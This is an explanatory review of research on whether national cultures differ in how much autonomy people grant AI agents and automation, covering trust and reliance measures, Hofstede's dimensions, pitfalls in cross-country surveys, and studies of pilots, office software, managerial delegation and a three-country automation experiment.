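# Do national cultures differ in how much autonomy they grant AI agents?

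## What it means to grant an AI agent autonomy, and how national culture is measured

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, rather than only giving answers. Its autonomy is how much it may decide and do before a person must approve. People and companies set that limit in different places. A modest number of studies have looked at whether these differences vary by country, beginning in the 1990s with comparisons of how airline pilots from different countries felt about cockpit automation. Any differences between countries could reflect culture, but also income, experience with the technology, the political system or the way people answer surveys.

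A person who asks an AI agent to book and pay for a week in Lisbon can give it more or less autonomy. With little autonomy, the agent lists flights and hotels, and the person does the booking. With more, the agent picks the flights and fills in the forms, but stops before each payment until the person agrees, which is called an approval step. With the most autonomy, the agent holds the card details, buys everything and sends a summary afterwards.

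The software could be identical in all of these cases. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build their scale on this point: autonomy is a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. They grade it by the role left to the user. Applied to the trip, their five levels look like this:

| The user's role | What happens with the trip |
|---|---|
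| Operator | The person plans the trip. The agent looks up a fare or fills in a form on request. |
| Collaborator | The two share a plan. The agent compares flights while the person picks a hotel, and the person can take over at any time. |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks about preferences along the way. |
| Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step, such as a payment. |
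| Observer | The agent books and pays. The person can read a log or switch the agent off. |

Ladders of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment by remote control.

A single scale of autonomy can hide differences in what people want to delegate. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults and found that how much collaboration people thought a task needed had no relation to how much of it they wanted automated, after controlling for trust and other answers. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". That person would delegate nearly all of the work but keep the final authority.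 Wheeler and colleagues therefore treat execution, collaboration, leadership and authority as separate choices. Two countries with the same average on a scale of "desired automation" could differ considerably in who people want to give final approval.

### Trust, acceptance, reliance and delegation

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their model, which draws on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. The traveller might believe that the agent finds correct fares, feel comfortable leaving the trip to it, and intend to let it pay. But if her bank blocks the transaction, or setting up the card takes longer than booking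 by hand, she might book the trip herself. She would then report high trust on a questionnaire even though her bank statement showed no purchase by the agent.

Reliance is behaviour: acting on a system's output, or letting it act. Researchers measure it by observation. Where the output is a number, they can use the "weight of advice":

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

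If the traveller guesses that a fair price is 400 euros, the agent suggests 300 and she settles on 340, the weight is 0.6 because she has moved 60 percent of the way to the agent's figure.

Using "trust" for both an attitude and a behaviour causes confusion. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) give two examples in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (XAI is explainable AI). In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the machine, called the result trust, and found that explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a survey scale and found that their explanations did not change it. The two results do not contradict each other, because Lai and Tan measured behaviour rather than trust.

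More reliance is also not always better. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the term "appropriate reliance" only for people who follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. A population that accepted every suggestion would score highest on reliance but poorly on appropriate reliance.

Acceptance is the willingness to adopt a technology and keep using it. Much of the research on acceptance uses the technology acceptance model, which predicts use from how useful and easy to use people think a tool is. Someone can fully accept an agent but grant it little autonomy, for example by using it only for hotel suggestions.

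Delegation goes further than taking advice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it as handing over authority and responsibility along with part of a task, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. A traveller who takes advice about a flight still makes the choice herself, but if she delegates the booking, she gives up that choice before she knows which flight it will be. Tomašev and colleagues add that much depends on whether anyone can undo the result. A bad search wastes a minute, while a bad booking on a non-refundable ticket loses the fare.

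Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found that trust and delegation can diverge in the same people within a 45-minute session. They gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. After each task, the students rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, each on a five-point scale. When the agent worked out which file was the final version of an assignment, trust averaged 3.80 and the wish for approval 2.40. When it wrote and sent an email to a professor, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish for approval rose to 4.65. Most of the students thought the email was adequate. One student who had told the agent to send it still felt that it should have stopped for a review first.

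Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, the feeling that the work was fine but the agent should have asked. Their design cannot separate the effect of the email being irreversible from the effect of another person reading it, and the sample was only 20 students at one university. Still, measuring only trust would have missed most of the change.

Trust in AI and reliance on it could also diverge at the level of whole countries. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students describe AI as bad at mathematics and use it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Similarly, people in a country where a lawyer or a doctor costs a month's wages might trust AI little but rely on it heavily. Where human help is good and cheap, people might trust AI more and rely on it less.

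Acceptance and delegation can also diverge. Suppose 80 percent of adults in country A use agents but only 2 percent let them spend money, while in country B 20 percent use them and 10 percent let them spend money. Country A has four times country B's rate of use but a fifth of its rate of delegated spending, so anyone ranking the two on "openness to AI agents" has to specify which measure they mean.

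### Hofstede's dimensions

Most attempts to quantify national culture go back to Geert Hofstede. While working as a psychologist at IBM between 1967 and 1973, he collected survey data from more than 100,000 people in 50 countries and three regions, according to *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research*, a short summary of the work. He derived four dimensions by comparing country averages, and later work added two more.

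Three of the six dimensions matter most for automation. Power distance is how readily a society accepts inequality of rank. For example, the textbook chapter *Dimensional Models of Culture* says that people in high power distance cultures openly accept that a boss ranks higher and deserves more formal respect. Uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity and how much they want rules to deal with it. Individualism is the degree to which people look after themselves and make their own choices, rather than belonging to groups that protect them in return for loyalty. The other dimensions (masculinity, long-term orientation and indulgence) are less obviously relevant to whether a person or an AI agent should make a payment.

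These cultural dimensions don't include a theory of AI agents, so researchers have to derive the predictions themselves. They usually predict that people who dislike the unknown (high uncertainty avoidance) will want more approval steps, and that people used to dealing with strangers (high individualism) will trust a new system sooner. On the second point, Lee and See cite a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents in which the Americans trusted other people in general more, while the Japanese valued personal relationships more. For power distance, the usual prediction is that people in high-scoring cultures will defer to a machine whose judgment seems better than their own.

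Each of these can also work in the opposite direction. A person who hates surprises may prefer software to a travel clerk because the software applies the same rule every time, while the clerk is inconsistent. An individualist may trust the agent and still refuse to let it choose her holiday, because she values making the choice herself.

The scores have well-known weaknesses. They originally came from employees of a single company, IBM, half a century ago. Sampling one company does remove one source of difference between countries, because all the staff had the same employer, and later studies of pilots, civil service managers and well-off consumers supported the original results. The age of the data and the scores' overlap with wealth are harder to defend. Rich countries tend to score high on individualism, so a correlation between individualism and any use of AI may really be a correlation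 with income.

A single number also flattens a large country. Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023), in *From OECD to India*, point out that India's customs, traditions and languages vary from region to region, and then characterise it by its aggregate scores all the same. (The OECD is a club of mostly rich economies.)

### Dignity, face and honour

Another objection is that Hofstede measured values rather than behaviour. Chien, Lewis and colleagues compared operators of an automated route planner in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. They accept that his dimensions help explain attitudes and social organisation, but argue that they do not directly predict behaviour. They prefer to classify societies into three types according to what a person's worth is based on, because this describes norms for how people typically deal with each other.

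In dignity cultures, common in Western Europe and North America, worth is internal and people judge themselves by their own standards. Courts enforce contracts, so people can trust strangers until they have a reason not to. Chien and colleagues predict that operators from these cultures will start with more trust in automation.

In face cultures, which are common in East Asia, a person's worth depends on how others see them and on whether they fulfil a role in a stable hierarchy. Institutions watch for breaches of the norms and punish them, which lets people cooperate smoothly without much trust. Operators in these cultures are predicted to accept a machine's recommendation even when they do not understand its basis, because it comes from an authoritative source.

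In honour cultures, which Chien and colleagues locate in the Middle East, Latin America and the Mediterranean, people must assert and defend their worth. Hierarchies are unstable, trust in laws and institutions is low, and nobody wants to be taken advantage of. Operators from these cultures should therefore be the least willing to go along with a system that is highly automated or whose workings they cannot see.

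In the trip example, the American would hand over the card fairly quickly, the Taiwanese traveller would accept the itinerary because the system produced it, and the Turkish traveller would want to see the fares first. The prediction for the Taiwanese traveller is about reliance that requires hardly any trust, which is another reason to distinguish reliance from trust.

This classification and Hofstede's scores can lead to different predictions. Chien and colleagues put honour cultures in the middle of the range on power distance and collectivism. If willingness to delegate follows either of those dimensions, honour countries should fall between dignity and face countries, but if it follows the norms of honour, they should rank lowest. Data could show which prediction is correct.

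Power distance poses a worse problem, because the theory can make opposite predictions from the same score. Suppose a traveller with great respect for rank uses a booking agent. If she sees it as an authority, like a system issued by a ministry, she will defer to it. If she sees it as a junior clerk, she will expect it to check with her before every payment, because juniors carry out instructions and refer decisions upwards.

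What power distance predicts depends on the rank people assign to the AI agent, which researchers cannot infer from a 1970 survey of IBM staff. Unless researchers commit to a prediction beforehand, they can claim support for the theory whether high power distance countries delegate more or less. A better test would stay within one country and present the same agent to half the participants as an expert system and to the other half as an assistant. The prediction about face has the same problem because it assumes that the agent is an authority, whereas companies usually sell AI agents as assistants.

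### How country comparisons go wrong

Even with a clear prediction, the survey numbers can mislead. The countries and figures in the examples that follow are invented.

Response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the question. For example, people in country C might give an average of 3.9 out of 5 to the statement "I would let an agent pay without asking me", while people in country D give 3.3. If the averages are also 3.9 and 3.3 for the opposite statement, "An agent should always ask me before it pays", people in C probably just agree more with statements in general. Without the reversed statement, their higher score on the first one would look like greater support for autonomy.

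A tendency to choose extreme answers also distorts comparisons between countries. If half of each country is in favour and half against, but people in C answer 5 or 1 while people in D answer 4 or 2, both averages are 3. But the share who "strongly agree" is 50 percent in C and zero in D.

Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Statisticians often model the answer to one item as

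$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta$$

plus random error, where $\eta$ is the person's actual trust, $\lambda$ is how strongly the item responds to trust, and $\tau$ is the baseline from which people answer it. Comparing two countries' averages is safe only if $\tau$ and $\lambda$ match across them.

Suppose true trust is 3 in both countries and is measured with a four-item scale. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the score on an item is 4. This holds for all four items in C, so the scale averages 4.0. In D, one item ("I would use the system without checking it") sounds like an admission of carelessness, and its baseline $\tau$ drops to −1. The score on that item is 2, and the scale averages 3.5, half a point lower than in C even though the two populations are equally trusting. A shifted baseline can also hide a real difference in trust.

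Research on trust still faces this problem. Chien (2016), in *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, notes that when Wasti and colleagues tried a widely used trust scale in the United States, Turkey and Singapore, they found "poor psychometric properties across the board". Chien built a new questionnaire partly for that reason. When a survey reports national averages without an invariance test, readers can't tell whether its items measure the same thing in each country.

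The remaining mistake is to infer a person's views from their country's average. Suppose willingness to delegate averages 60 out of 100 in country E and 50 in country F, and is normally distributed in both with a standard deviation of 20. Even with that ten-point gap, a randomly chosen person from F would be more willing to delegate than a randomly chosen person from E about 36% of the time.

Relationships between variables can even reverse. Here are two people from each of two countries:

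| Country | Deference to authority (0–100) | Purchases left to the agent, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 20 | 5 |
| G | 40 | 3 |
| H | 60 | 7 |
| H | 80 | 5 |

H averages more deference than G (70 against 30) and more delegation (6 purchases against 4). The more deferential country therefore delegates more, even though within each country the more deferential person delegates less. A company that used the country-level pattern to set defaults for individual users would get them backwards.

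Hofstede warned against confusing his dimensions with differences between individuals, and the same warning applies to dignity, face and honour cultures. Chien, Lewis and colleagues had no validated way to measure how strongly each participant held the norms of a face or honour culture, so they compared whole national groups. They acknowledge that these groups also differed in field of study, since the Americans came from information science and the Taiwanese and Turks from business.

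### From attitudes to records of use

Some kinds of evidence on national differences show much more directly than others how much autonomy people grant AI agents. General attitudes are the least direct evidence. Surveys of whether people trust AI are cheap and cover many countries, but they mostly measure what Chien's dissertation calls general trust, a disposition towards technology at large. Specific trust, which is trust in one system for one job, forms through use.

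Stated willingness is a closer measure of granted autonomy, because a question can name a specific action, such as letting an agent pay for a trip. But people can say yes without handing over any control, and they may not know where their limit lies until an agent crosses it, as the student with the email discovered.

Laboratory experiments record what people do. Agrawal and colleagues had participants play drone operators, with no real lives at stake. Participants had 30 seconds to choose among three options, with advice from an AI or a human expert. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire afterwards, and reliance by whether the participant followed the advice. In one version, the expert had already decided and the participant could only step in to overrule that decision, which is closer to delegation than taking advice is.

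The groups also differed in ways unrelated to nationality. Among the Indian participants, 81 percent had studied mathematics, compared with 36 percent of the OECD group, and 24 percent were women, compared with 58 percent. The two groups were also recruited through different websites.

Records of actual use come closest to measuring how much autonomy people grant an agent. They show which permissions people give, which payments they let through and how often they interrupt, in situations that involve real money and real mistakes. However, they cover only people who already use the product, and they reflect its default settings as well as its users' wishes. If 30 percent of an agent's users in one country turn off the approval step and 15 percent do in another, the reason may be culture, or it may be that more of the first country's users are programmers.

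## Pilots, office workers and managers: the studies of the 1990s and 2000s

In the 1990s, airline pilots could already program a route and have the autopilot and flight management computer fly most of it. The pilots decided how much to leave to these systems. Aircraft and procedures were similar everywhere, and many people in the industry believed that nationality made no difference in the cockpit.

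### Pilots

Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas tested that belief. They added statements about flying to Hofstede's survey of work attitudes and asked pilots how strongly they agreed with each. Their work eventually covered more than 15,000 pilots in over twenty countries. Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt published the results on automation in 1997, in the first large cross-national study of the subject.

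The size of the national differences surprised Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues. *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management* reports that pilots from countries with high power distance (a readiness to accept inequality of rank) liked automation more and were more likely to use it in all circumstances. Swiss, Norwegian and Swedish pilots scored lowest on a scale that combined preference for automation with reliance on it, while Korean, Mexican and Brazilian pilots scored highest. The scale came from a questionnaire, so pilots reported their own reliance on automation.

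The link with power distance is weaker than it looks. Across the 17 countries that appear in the group's published rankings for both automation and power distance, the rank correlation is about 0.76, but nearly all of that comes from the difference between seven countries and the other ten. The seven with the highest power distance (Cyprus, Malaysia, Mexico, Korea, Brazil, Taiwan and the Philippines) are also the seven keenest on automation. The correlation is roughly zero within that group and only 0.18 among the other ten. Swiss pilots were the least keen of all, although eight of the 17 countries had lower power distance than Switzerland.

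The rankings show a gap between western Europe, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa on one side and Asian and Latin American countries plus Cyprus on the other. The two groups differ in power distance, but also in income and individualism. They may also differ in how readily people agree with survey statements, which could raise a country's score on both scales.

Helmreich and colleagues suggest that pilots in some cultures may see the computer as a "high status, electronic crewmember not to be questioned". They consider this dangerous in many situations, for the same reason they worry about junior pilots who won't challenge a captain. The suggestion would resolve the ambiguity in power distance by giving the machine a high rank. But they made it after seeing an unexpected result, so the same data can't also test it.

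Uncertainty avoidance, which was supposed to make people want more approval steps, predicts the results less well. The Texas group measured a version of it called "Rules and Order", the belief that every situation needs a written procedure and that nobody should ever break the organisation's rules. Taiwan, Korea and the Philippines scored highest, and all three were in the bloc that favoured automation. American pilots scored very low and were in the less enthusiastic bloc. These results better fit the opposite prediction, that people who like rules will like a machine that follows them.

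Merritt later tested whether Hofstede's dimensions replicate among pilots, using answers from 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. Hofstede's own questions and formulas worked less well than an analysis in which the questions representing a dimension could differ between the pilots and Hofstede's sample. In that analysis, the pilots' country scores correlated with Hofstede's at 0.96 for individualism, 0.87 for power distance, 0.75 for masculinity and 0.68 for uncertainty avoidance. The two sets of uncertainty avoidance scores therefore share less than half of their variance.

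This is good evidence that some of the differences Hofstede found at IBM reflected countries rather than the company, because national differences also appeared among pilots, who have a strong professional culture of their own. It doesn't establish that power distance is why some pilots like automation.

It is also unclear what attitude surveys of pilots measure. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a draft study of American pilots, repeated 15 questions from a survey Earl Wiener published in 1989. The pattern of answers was nearly the same, even though ten years had passed, the airline and aircraft were different, and the pilots had more experience with automated planes. In interviews at another airline, pilots who had never flown an automated aircraft raised the same concerns as those who had. One pilot objected, "I don't want a computer interpreting what I do."

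The draft's explanation is that pilots share ideas about automation, such as "it does everything, so your skills erode", and that survey answers reflect these ideas as well as what pilots have learned from experience. The researchers used the interviews to predict whether answers to each question would cluster around one view or split into two camps. They were right on nine of the ten questions for which they made a prediction, but they had already looked at the survey data. If they are correct, a national difference in attitudes could reflect what pilots in each country tell each other about automation. That would be a kind of culture, but it could change much faster than a nation's respect for rank.

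Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation surveyed 1,268 pilots of advanced aircraft in the Asia-Pacific region, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The pilots were very positive about automation in general, but most liked to fly part of each trip by hand, and the automation could still surprise them.

Boeing commissioned a review of these questions because it sells the same aircraft to airlines all over the world. Hutchins, Holder and Pérez (2002), in *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*, objected to looking for national traits. Mumaw and Holder (2002), in *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?*, summarise the objection, which is that the approach that grew out of Hofstede's work treats culture as something fixed in a person early in life that then shows in everything they do. Hutchins and colleagues proposed instead studying how people use the resources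 around them to decide what to do.

On this view, a Korean pilot who leaves the autopilot on might be following his airline's policy, or freeing his attention to deal with air traffic control in a foreign language. He could do either without deferring to the computer. These cases would be hard to distinguish with a questionnaire about general attitudes, but an observer in the cockpit might be able to tell them apart.

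### Office workers

Research on office software started from a different question: why do people use some systems and ignore others? Fred Davis set out the technology acceptance model in his doctoral thesis at MIT, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems* (1985). It works like this:

1. An office worker meets a new system, such as email, and forms two beliefs about it. Perceived usefulness is how much she thinks it will improve her work. Perceived ease of use is how little effort she thinks it will take.
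2. Ease of use affects usefulness, because a system that takes less effort leaves more time for the job itself.
3. The two beliefs shape her attitude to the system and, in later versions of the model, her intention to use it.
4. That intention predicts whether she uses it.

In a simplified form, with $E$ for perceived ease of use, $U$ for perceived usefulness and $I$ for intention:

$$U = aE + \text{other influences}$$

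$$I = bU + cE$$

Culture could change the beliefs in this model, so that people in one country find the same program less useful than people elsewhere. It could also change the strength of the links, the coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.1. A one-point improvement in ease of use then raises intention by 0.4 points, of which 0.3 comes through usefulness. In a country where $b$ is only 0.2, the same improvement raises intention by 0.2 points. A company that simplified its software would get half the increase in intention there, even if people in both countries started with identical beliefs.

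Straub, Keil and Brenner tested the model in the United States, Switzerland and Japan in 1997. *The Value of TAM Antecedents in Global IS Development and Research* recounts that it held in the first two countries but failed in Japan. Japanese workers' beliefs about a system did not predict their use of it in the way the model requires. If they had only thought less of the system than Americans did, the result would have been consistent with the model.

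With only three countries, the study cannot show why the links were weaker in Japan, which differs from Switzerland and the United States in language, office hierarchy, hiring practices and much else. The questionnaire may also have worked less well in Japanese, which would weaken the links because noisy measures of belief predict behaviour poorly. The study is still a reason not to assume that an American model applies everywhere.

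Later researchers tried to find the feature. Some added "subjective norms", meaning what a person thinks others expect of her, and compared China with the United States. Srite and Karahanna (2006), in *National Cultural Values in Technology Acceptance*, studied how national culture influences individuals' acceptance of technology, focusing on the cultural values each person holds. This is a better design than giving every Japanese respondent Japan's average score.

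Even a perfect acceptance model would predict only whether people use a technology, not how much autonomy they grant it. Email in the 1990s did what its users told it to do, so researchers had little reason to ask what users would let it do on its own.

### Managers who delegate to people

Head offices have to decide what their managers can do without asking. A plant manager who wants a new machine, for example, may be able to order it or may need approval first. In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen measured how much plant managers could decide on their own in almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturing firms in 12 countries.

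In the summer of 2006, interviewers for Bloom and colleagues telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without prior authorisation. They also asked who really made decisions about hiring permanent shop-floor workers, introducing new products, and sales and marketing. The interviewers scored these last three answers from 1, where head office took every decision, to 5, where the plant manager had complete power. Bloom and colleagues then put all four answers on a common scale and averaged them.

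The scores reflect practice rather than formal rules. A manager who needed head office to sign off, but said it had never refused, got a 4. If head office agreed about 80 percent of the time, the score was 3. Similarly, an AI agent whose user approves every request has more autonomy than one whose user sometimes refuses, even if both agents have the same settings requiring approval.

This method avoids some of the problems with the pilot surveys. The questions were open, and the managers didn't know anyone was scoring them. Most interviewers covered several countries, so the researchers could adjust for each interviewer's scoring habits. In 72 of the firms, a second interviewer also spoke to a manager at another plant, and the two scores correlated at 0.51. A single firm's score is therefore fairly noisy, but averages over hundreds of firms are much steadier.

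Plant managers had the most freedom in Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, with Germany in the same group overall. They had the least in China, India, Japan and Greece, and the rest of Europe was in between. The ranking also depended on the decision. Japanese plant managers had little say over hiring, since firms hired people for life, but more over investment. A single national score for "willingness to delegate" would have hidden this variation.

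The differences between countries are statistically significant, but they account for only about 15 percent of the variation in decentralisation. Neither country nor industry explains about 81 percent of it, so firms in the same country can differ widely in how much they delegate.

Bloom and colleagues explain the national pattern with trust. In their model, problems arrive at a plant, some common and some rare. The plant manager learns to handle the common ones, up to a cut-off $z$, and these make up a share $F(z)$ of the total. The rest go to the chief executive, who always solves them correctly but has limited time. The manager handles a delegated problem correctly with probability $\lambda$, which stands for trust. Expected output per plant is

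$$1 - F(z)(1-\lambda)$$

Delegating more means losing some output to bad decisions, but the chief executive can then run more plants. The most profitable cut-off satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda - w}{k} = z + \frac{1-F(z)}{f(z)}$$

where $w$ is the manager's wage, $k$ is the cost of training and $f(z)$ is how common problems at the cut-off are. Because rarer problems come later in the order, a higher $\lambda$ always leads to a higher $z$.

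The effect can be large. This example uses invented values of 0.5 for both $w$ and $k$, with $F(z) = 2z - z^2$. A chief executive who thinks managers get 80 percent of problems right should delegate 36 percent of the problems. If she thinks they get 90 percent right, she should delegate 84 percent, and she can run four times as many plants.

The effect in the data is much smaller. Bloom and colleagues measured trust as the share of people in the head office's region (or country, for foreign multinationals) who told the World Values Survey that "most people can be trusted". With no other controls, a share 12 percentage points higher was associated with 0.15 of a standard deviation more decentralisation. This fell to 0.07 after they controlled for the plant's country, its industry, workers' education and many other factors. On that estimate, a rise in trust from the level in Assam, India (13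 percent) to the level in Norrland, Sweden (76 percent) would increase decentralisation by less than 0.4 of a standard deviation.

The link with trust was strong when the chief executive worked at a different site from the plant and could not watch what happened there. When the chief executive worked at the plant, the link was less than a third as large, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero.

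Multinationals provide the best evidence that culture plays a part, because plants in the same place share the same local economy and courts. A Swedish company's plant in California would typically have more freedom than a French company's plant there. Plants also had more freedom when people in the parent company's country trusted people from the plant's country more. This held when Bloom and colleagues used only the part of that trust predicted by religious similarity between the two countries, which firms can't influence. Even plants whose managers were all local showed the influence of the parent's country, which suggests that head offices apply their home country's habits of delegation abroad.

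### From people to machines

In countries with higher power distance, bosses tend to delegate less to their subordinates, but pilots tend to hand over more to the computer. Across the 12 countries that Bloom and colleagues studied, the correlation between power distance and decentralisation had an absolute value of 0.80. They describe a high score on the power distance index as a preference for self-determination, which reverses the usual reading. On the usual reading, more power distance goes with less delegation. Swedish and American firms should be the most willing to let software act alone if people delegate to machines as they do to other people, but the pilot surveys point the other way.

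The two findings are compatible if both depend on rank. A chief executive who delegates to a plant manager gives power to a subordinate. If Helmreich's suggestion is right, a pilot who leaves the decision to a high-status computer is deferring to something of higher rank. People in a society with great respect for rank would delegate less to subordinates and defer more to high-status computers.

This is still speculation, since the evidence comes from different people, mostly in different countries. Only Germany, Italy, Sweden and the United States appear in both the automation ranking for pilots and the study of firms. The two sets of results seem to conflict most in Asia, but no Asian country appears in both.

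The kind of trust involved may also be different. Bloom and colleagues mainly consider dishonesty, such as a plant manager taking a bribe from an equipment seller, but they add that a chief executive might instead worry about honest mistakes. Software doesn't take bribes, so a boss who distrusts people could prefer it to a human manager. But she might also distrust the people who build and sell it. A survey question about whether "most people can be trusted" doesn't show which reaction would be stronger.

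The nearest evidence on technology comes from a 2009 working paper by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, which found that more decentralised firms got higher returns from information technology. That suggests computers are worth more to a firm whose managers are free to act on what they learn from them. But the finding doesn't show how much freedom people give to the computers themselves. To find out whether managers who delegate more to people also delegate more to computers, researchers would have to measure both in the same managers.

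### What researchers believed by about 2010

By about 2010, researchers had reasonable grounds to think that national culture, including power distance, affected how people responded to automation. Designers of ordinary software were also using Hofstede's scores, with less evidence to support doing so. In the doctoral thesis *Cultural Models in HCI*, Oshlyansky found very little evidence that such models applied to human-computer interaction, and no large study across many countries that had tested them.

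Pilots were not representative of the wider population. They had all passed demanding training, the large replication included only men, and their employers chose the aircraft. Their answers could show which countries' pilots felt better about a machine already in place, but not who would have bought it or how a nurse or a shopkeeper in the same country would have felt. The study of firms came much closer to measuring behaviour, but it covered only human agents.

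None of these studies gave people in several countries the same machine, let it make mistakes, and recorded when they overruled it. Chien, Lewis and colleagues came closer in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (2016), with experiments on imperfect automation.

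## Controlled experiments with automation in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, 2015–2020

Shih-Yi Chien, Michael Lewis, Katia Sycara, Jyi-Shane Liu and Asiye Kumru gave students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey the same simulator, with automation that sometimes made mistakes, and recorded how often the students went along with it. They chose the three countries to represent dignity, face and honour cultures, respectively. Their two main articles, from 2018 and 2020, describe the same 360 students, who did two jobs at once in the simulator. Each article covers one of the jobs, so the second doesn't replicate the first.

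### A trust questionnaire for three countries

Chien built the group's trust questionnaire by collecting 110 statements from eight older questionnaires and cutting them down over several rounds. In the first test across countries, 311 students answered 50 of the statements. The Taiwanese and Turkish students rated smartphones and GPS, but the Americans, who came from an army war college, rated automation they had used in military service and an iPad issued by the college.

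The final scale has 18 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. Nine measure general trust, and the students in the main experiment answered these about smartphones before using the simulator. The other nine measure trust in a specific system, and the students answered these about the simulator's aids after each session. Chien chose the final 18 using answers from the main experiment, so the same data served both to build the scale and to compare the countries.

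Chien then tested measurement invariance by checking whether each statement tracked trust equally strongly in all three countries (the $\lambda$ in the model of survey answers above). Neither half of the questionnaire passed at first. In the general half, the statement that a smartphone raises one's chances of performing better tracked trust less closely in Taiwan. In the specific half, the statement that the system "uses appropriate methods to reach decisions" tracked trust least closely in the United States. Once Chien let $\lambda$ vary between countries for these two statements, the general half passed easily and the specific half barely passed. Chien concluded that researchers could use the scores to compare levels of trust across cultures.

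That conclusion goes too far. Comparing averages also requires people in each country to answer from the same baseline ($\tau$), which Chien did not test. The translation is one reason to doubt that they did. The English and Chinese versions are about a "smart phone", while the Turkish version has "cep telefonu", which means any mobile phone. These are the average scores for general trust:

| Statements about the phone | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
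|---|---|---|---|
| It improves my performance | 3.58 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| Its information is good and sufficient | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.07 |
| It helps under heavy workload, and saves effort and risk | 3.46 | 2.86 | 3.18 |
| All nine statements | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |

Turkey's low overall score comes almost entirely from the three statements about information. Without them, Turkey and Taiwan would score about the same (3.36 and 3.32), and the United States would score 3.52. A student who pictured a basic mobile phone would have good reason to rate its information lower, regardless of culture. This problem isn't visible in the manuscript of the 2020 article, which replaces "smart phone" with "decision aid" in the same statements.

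### The simulator

Each student supervised five unmanned aircraft. When an aircraft reached its destination, the student searched a blurry picture for an assigned target, such as a red car, and decided whether to attack. In the meantime, the student had to keep the aircraft from colliding or flying through hazard zones. After a 20-minute tutorial, each student did two ten-minute sessions, one with the aircraft flying twice as fast.

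The researchers recruited 120 students each from the University of Pittsburgh, National Chengchi University and Özyeğin University. The students were about 20 years old and mostly women, and they had all gone to school in the country they represented. None had experience with this kind of work. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of the automation.

### Finding targets

The 2018 article *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* describes a task in which students searched pictures for targets. An aid called the target finder drew a box around a suspected target and coloured the picture's border red if a target was likely, yellow if it was uncertain, and green if there was probably nothing there. Red and green were right 80 percent of the time. Yellow was right 80 percent of the time for half the students and 20 percent for the other half. Before deciding, a student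 could press "Check" and wait three seconds for a sharper picture.

Chien and colleagues derived ten hypotheses from Hofstede's dimensions and from the theory of dignity, face and honour. The table gives their verdict on each, with the evidence.

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Americans start with the most trust | Confirmed | General trust was highest in the United States |
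| 2. If their organisation encourages use, Taiwanese students trust and rely on the aid most | Partly confirmed | Taiwanese and American trust was similar, and no condition varied encouragement |
| 3. Unreliability lowers trust everywhere, but Taiwanese students keep relying on the aid | Partly confirmed | Less reliable aids earned less trust, and Taiwanese students most often followed the aid after its first error |
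| 4. After an error, Taiwanese trust recovers fastest and Turkish trust slowest | Partly confirmed | Turkish students followed the aid after an error slightly more often than Americans |
| 5. Americans and Turks are more self-confident, so they rely on the aid less | Confirmed | All three groups agreed with the aid about equally often |
| 6. Turkish and Taiwanese students check more than Americans | Rejected | Turkish students checked least |
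| 7. Turkish students need longer to reach the same trust | Confirmed | Their trust was generally lower, but nobody measured how long it took to build |
| 8. After a failure, Turkish students abandon the aid or regain trust slowly | Rejected | They went on following it |
| 9. Everyone accepts more suggestions or checks less when busy | Confirmed | Students accepted more alarms when busy, but checked about as often |
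| 10. Taiwanese trust depends more on the aid's purpose | Rejected | Higher reliability gave no special boost to Taiwanese trust in its purpose |

In their abstract, Chien and colleagues describe the results as consistent with all ten hypotheses, but in the discussion they reject three and find only partial support for another three. Of the four they count as confirmed, hypothesis 1 is about trust in phones, hypothesis 9 predicts no difference between cultures, and the evidence for hypotheses 5 and 7 doesn't really test them.

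Nationality had small effects. Chien and colleagues measured effect sizes with eta squared, roughly the share of the variation a factor accounts for after setting the other factors aside. For how often students agreed with an alarm, eta squared was 0.77 for the aid's reliability and 0.003 for country. Country's largest effect was on accuracy, at 0.06. American students made the right decision 82 percent of the time, Taiwanese students 80 percent and Turkish students 76 percent.

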